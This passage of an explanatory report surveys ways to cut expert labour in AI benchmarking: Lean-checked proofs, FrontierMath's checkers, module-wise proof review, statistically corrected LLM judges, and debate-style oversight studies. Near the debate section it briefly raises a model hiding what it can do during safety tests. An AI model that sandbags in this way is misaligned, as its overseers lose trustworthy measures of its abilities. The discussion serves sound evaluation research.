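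Formal checking also does little to help people understand a result. OpenAI's solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids, came with a Lean proof. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) have little doubt that it is correct, but find the ordinary-language version mostly incomprehensible. For the Riemann hypothesis, Rubinstein used AI models to write a 265-page guide that reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright. Five days after the release, a compact edition of the Lean proof had cut the code to about 113,000 lines, which should make the ideas easier to find.

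Evaluators may be able to find out whether a model can solve a famous problem without understanding the solution. But to learn whether the model had a new idea or cleverly combined old ones, they have to wait for mathematicians to read the proof.

Formalisation can also shift work from referees to authors. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, submitted a long paper on magic squares to a number theory journal. Instead of looking for errors, the reviewer advised him to formalise the argument with the help of AI agents. When he did, he found that his proof depended on a claim he had never proved. The reviewer had needed only enough time to write a short note. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model can follow to check their own papers. A benchmark could likewise require AI developers to formalise their proofs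 and accept only those that compile.

### Benchmarks that check their own answers

FrontierMath Erdős, the benchmark of 68 open problems, works this way. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester chose the problems from the 652 then unsolved on his website about the mathematician Paul Erdős. Volunteers and staff on a Google DeepMind project had already written formal statements for 50 of them. AI models wrote the other 18, which Bloom reviewed. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that it is not expert in Lean and is looking for further reviewers.

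Once the statements are right, nobody has to read a proof to score a model. A program compares the submitted theorem with the official statement, checks that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms, and runs the proof through the kernel again. In the first evaluation, five models each attempted all 68 problems, making 340 attempts. If every attempt had produced a proof in ordinary language, refereeing them at First Proof's rate of about 12 hours each would have taken about 4,080 hours and cost about $367,200 at $90 an hour. The nominal computing budget, at $300 per attempt, was $102,000.

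This saving means more work for the models, which have to formalise their solutions as well as find them. Formalising an OpenAI model's 18-page proof about distances between points took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mostly because Mathlib lacked a deep result that the paper could cite. A low score may therefore reflect missing definitions in Mathlib as well as weak mathematics.

Bloom's judgement also affects what the benchmark measures. Adamczewski and Bloom call the selection very personal, and seven of the problems are about Sidon sets, a topic Bloom particularly likes. Epoch AI (2026) reports that people or AI systems have solved 17 of the 68 problems since August, so somebody will have to choose replacements.

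FrontierMath: Open Problems asks for something that an ordinary program can test, such as a graph with certain properties, instead of using Lean. Mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of three decides whether each is important enough. Someone has to write a separate checking program for each problem. Epoch AI tests these programs on related problems with known solutions, and counts a model's solution only after a mathematician has confirmed it.

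The custom programs are less reliable than a kernel. Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because the programs for them would not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. It estimates that 10 to 40 percent of the problems have no solution of the required kind. The programs can't check a proof that none exists, so mathematicians would have to judge it. FrontierMath Erdős mostly avoids this difficulty, since a model can succeed by disproving a conjecture.

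### Models as proofreaders

Although most proofs are not written in Lean and most answer keys don't contain proofs, a model can still read them and tell an expert where to look. But a model that solves problems well may not be good at checking proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that Google's Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was only 50 percent accurate at grading olympiad proofs.

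One method for checking proofs borrows the structure of a formal proof but keeps ordinary language. A model rewrites the proof as a set of short modules, each with its assumptions, its conclusion and the argument between them. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that any earlier results it relies on are correct. Finally, it combines the objections into a verdict, leaving out trivial ones if the user wants. False steps and missing assumptions are easier to notice in a short module than in the middle of a long paper.

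The team tested this on 16 proofs from First Proof's second batch, using the referees' reports as the standard. The reports identified 24 errors:

| | Share of the referees' errors found | Share of the model's objections that matched one |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the whole proof | 54% | 76% |
| Model checks separate modules | 66% | 77% |

The improvement is only about three more errors found out of 24, so it could easily be smaller or larger on another set of proofs. The test also included only proofs on which the referees agreed, which were probably easier to judge. GPT-5.5 checked the proofs, extracted the list of errors from the referees' reports, and decided which of its own objections matched that list. A second model or a person would have been better for the matching.

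Research papers were harder to check. The team collected 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that their authors later disclosed. Even after eight runs with a smaller model, both methods missed roughly 40 percent of the known errors and raised several objections per paper that matched no known error. Some of these objections may have pointed to real errors the authors had not noticed.

Detection rates like these are useful for directing an expert's attention but too low for approving proofs. Suppose that 50 of 100 proofs each contain one serious error and the model finds 66 percent of the errors. Even with no false alarms, it would approve 17 flawed proofs along with the 50 correct ones, so about a quarter of the approved proofs would be wrong. An expert who has to certify a proof still needs to read the modules the model accepted.

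The AI-assisted review of FrontierMath also missed some errors, but it was valuable because it prompted a thorough human review. Reviewers would be less likely to repeat a model's mistakes if they solved the problem themselves before seeing the model's objections.

### Correcting a model judge with a few expert marks

A model judge can grade thousands of open-ended answers cheaply, but it may be systematically too generous or too strict. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, uses a small sample of expert grades to measure that bias and remove it from the average grade. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) contrasts this approach with most earlier work, which tried to build a better judge.

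Suppose a model judge marks 1,000 outputs as pass or fail and passes 52 percent. Experts mark 100 outputs chosen at random. Of these, the judge passed 7 that the experts failed and failed 2 that the experts passed, so it was too generous by 5 percentage points on balance. The corrected pass rate is 52 − 5 = 47 percent. In general:

corrected score = average judge mark on all outputs + average of (expert mark − judge mark) on the sample

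The gain in precision depends on how much the marks vary. With a pass rate near one half, the variance of either kind of mark is about 0.25. The difference between the expert's mark and the judge's is usually zero, and its variance in this example is about 0.09. Using the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the standard error of the corrected score is

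√(0.25/1,000 + 0.09/100) ≈ 0.034

The 100 expert grades alone would give a standard error of √(0.25/100) = 0.05. To reach 0.034 without the judge, experts would have to grade about 217 outputs. The 0.034 figure assumes that the experts' 100 outputs are separate from the judge's 1,000. If they are among the 1,000, the standard error falls slightly, to 0.033, and experts working alone would have to grade about 236 outputs to match it.

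EuroExec's business experts needed about 50 minutes for each answer. At that pace, avoiding 117 gradings would save nearly 98 hours, or $8,800 at $90 an hour. But running the judge on more outputs soon stops helping. With a million outputs instead of 1,000, the same 100 expert marks would be only as informative as 278 expert marks without the judge, because the uncertainty about the judge's bias remains.

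A judge that often disagrees with the experts can make the estimate worse. The remedy is to give its marks less weight, from 1 for full weight down to 0 for ignoring them. The table uses the same example, with 100 expert marks and 1,000 separate outputs, and assumes that the judge is too generous as often as it is too strict:

| Outputs on which judge and expert disagree | Expert gradings it is worth, at full weight | Expert gradings it is worth, at the best weight |
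|---|---|---|
| 2% | 556 | 617 |
| 9% | 217 | 257 |
| 22.5% | 100 | 138 |
| 40% | 59 | 104 |

If a judge disagrees with experts 22.5 percent of the time, as often as HealthBench's physicians disagreed with each other, using it at full weight adds nothing to the 100 expert marks. The method therefore saves the most expert time in fields where experts agree, since a judge can hardly match experts who give different verdicts.

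The evaluator has to estimate the best weight from the same small sample, which is risky if the sample is tiny. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that with very few expert marks, the correction can do worse than using those marks alone. Its software requires at least 15 expert marks. In about 3.7 million simulated tests above that minimum, all with no real difference to find, the rate of false alarms stayed near its intended level even with a badly biased judge.

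Experts also have to mark a random selection. If they choose the outputs they find easiest, they measure the judge's bias on easy cases and apply it to difficult ones. A new model may need a new sample, because a judge can score one model's style accurately and another's too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a related correction that stays accurate when the outputs change, provided the judge meets certain assumptions.

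The correction moves the judge's average towards the experts' average, even if the experts are wrong. If all the experts wrongly pass 5 percent of the outputs because they learned the same mistake, the corrected score will be 5 points too high, and grading another thousand outputs will not reduce the error. The method also leaves individual marks uncorrected, so it can help a developer compare two medical assistants but can't help a patient judge whether a particular answer is safe.

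### Letting models argue

A less capable judge might decide correctly if stronger models did most of the work of finding each other's mistakes. In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and the judge chooses between them. Researchers proposed this in 2018 on the theory that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. But a judge who can't follow the argument may choose the more persuasive side.

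*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen et al., 2026) tested an alternative in which the models try to agree. Each model reads the other's argument, looks for the premise or step where they differ, and then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They repeat this for up to five rounds before the judge decides.

The test used 620 difficult questions, from GPQA, HLE and a similar collection, on which two stronger models had given different answers. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, both small and now old. Their average accuracy depended on the help they received:

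| Help for the judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| A debate between the two models | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from the two models | 57.0% |
| An attempt to resolve the disagreement | 62.1% |

Resolving the disagreement worked better than debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models and questions. But the stronger model in each pair was right 64.6 percent of the time before any discussion, so a judge who knew which model was stronger would have done slightly better by accepting its initial answer.

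The judge contributed very little. The two models agreed on at least 96 percent of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 such cases. Accepting a shared answer is sensible if the models usually agree on the truth, but it provides no protection when they agree on a wrong answer. On multiple-choice questions from HLE, judges were about 38 percent accurate when GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 discussed the questions, and about 57 percent accurate when the same two models gave separate arguments. The discussion evidently led the models to agree on many wrong answers.

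The method also doesn't help when both models make the same mistake from the start, because there is no disagreement to resolve. The test left out such questions. The method assumes that the models are honest, too, so it is poorly suited to safety tests of a model that might be hiding what it can do.

Disagreement resolution might be more useful for deciding what an expert should read. If two models agree on a 40-page proof except for one lemma, a referee could start with that lemma. The study did not test this with people, and someone would still have to check a sample of the steps the models agreed on.

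### Second reviews and public item pools

Organisers could ease some of the shortage by paying more people. In medicine and law, thousands of qualified professionals already work for expert-labour firms, so an organiser could hire reviewers from several countries and schools of thought. Hiring more people helps little in a subfield with eight specialists, unless organisers split the work. A physicist with general training can often find a missing unit or an ambiguous convention in a question, which leaves the specialists free to solve it.

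Paying a specialist who hasn't seen the author's answer to solve each question again is a good use of that money. If each HLE question took an hour, one such solution for all 2,500 would cost $225,000 at $90 an hour, less than half of the exam's prize pool. For the 338 current FrontierMath problems, at five hours each, it would cost about $152,000, adding 25 to 37 percent to the estimated fees for writing the problems. Organisers could hold back part of an author's fee until the specialist's solution matches the author's, which would give authors a reason to check their own work.

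Private companies have little reason to pay for benchmarks if everyone else shares the benefit. In the model by Esposito and Zhang, a producer who captures only part of a benchmark's value invests too little in it. They don't calculate the size of the shortfall, which could be large.

Suppose that the value of a benchmark grows with the square root of the number of items, and that every item costs the same. A producer who captures a share α of the value then buys only α² times the best number for society, so one who captures a tenth of the value buys a hundredth of that number. If a public funder paid 90 percent of the price of each item, the same producer would buy the full number. The square root is an invented example, but there would be some shortfall for any benchmark whose extra items are worth less and less.

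Esposito and Zhang recommend protected pools of test questions, funded wholly or partly with public money and managed independently. The managers would keep the questions secret and regularly replace old ones, but publish how they recruit experts, review questions and calculate scores. In the paper's model, publishing these procedures helps people judge the scores, but questions become less informative once they are published because developers can train on them.

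Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding errors in the questions. FutureHouse and Alibaba could audit HLE only because its questions were public, while most FrontierMath errors went undiscovered until Epoch AI looked for them. The managers of a secret question pool could pay outside auditors to solve a random sample each year, and publish questions when they retire them. If many of the retired questions turned out to have wrong answer keys, readers would know to distrust scores based on the current ones.

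A public pool would still need specialists to write and check its contents. It would mainly change who employs them, and it could let several governments and companies share an expert's work instead of each paying for a private version.

### Which fields gain most?

Mathematics can most reduce its dependence on experts, because a program can replace the referee for any proof that someone has formalised. Progress is uneven, however, and people have formalised few proofs in theoretical computer science. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about that field, suggests that the formal proofs are probably far longer than the human versions, which would explain the shortage. Software has a similar advantage when tests capture what the user wants. Cybersecurity does too, although experts still have to make sure that the target of an attack is realistic.

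In medicine, a logically valid argument can still lead doctors to harm a patient if the evidence is wrong. Fukui argues that a computer can repeat a study's calculations but can't decide whether a measurement captured what it was meant to, or whether a clinical judgement was wise. Similarly, in law, two competent lawyers may interpret the same precedent differently.

Both professions can use corrected model judges well because they have many outputs to grade and enough people to grade a random sample. The physicians' disagreements on HealthBench suggest that clearer questions and factual criteria should come first, since they would make the same expert marks more informative. Second reviews are also easier to buy in these fields than in research mathematics. However, both the experts and the corrected judge can still miss a requirement that the rubric leaves out.

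Evaluating biological risk requires finding rare dangerous answers as well as measuring average performance, because one answer that gives dangerous help can matter more than 999 that don't. If a model gives such an answer once in 1,000 outputs, experts who read a random 100 will miss it 90 percent of the time. Having a model search for suspicious outputs first can improve their chances, but only if that model can detect the danger.

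It is harder to recruit experts more widely when detailed test questions could help an attacker and some of the work needs a security clearance. Uplift trials depend less on expert opinion, but specialists still have to design the tasks and decide how closely a harmless experiment resembles the dangerous one.
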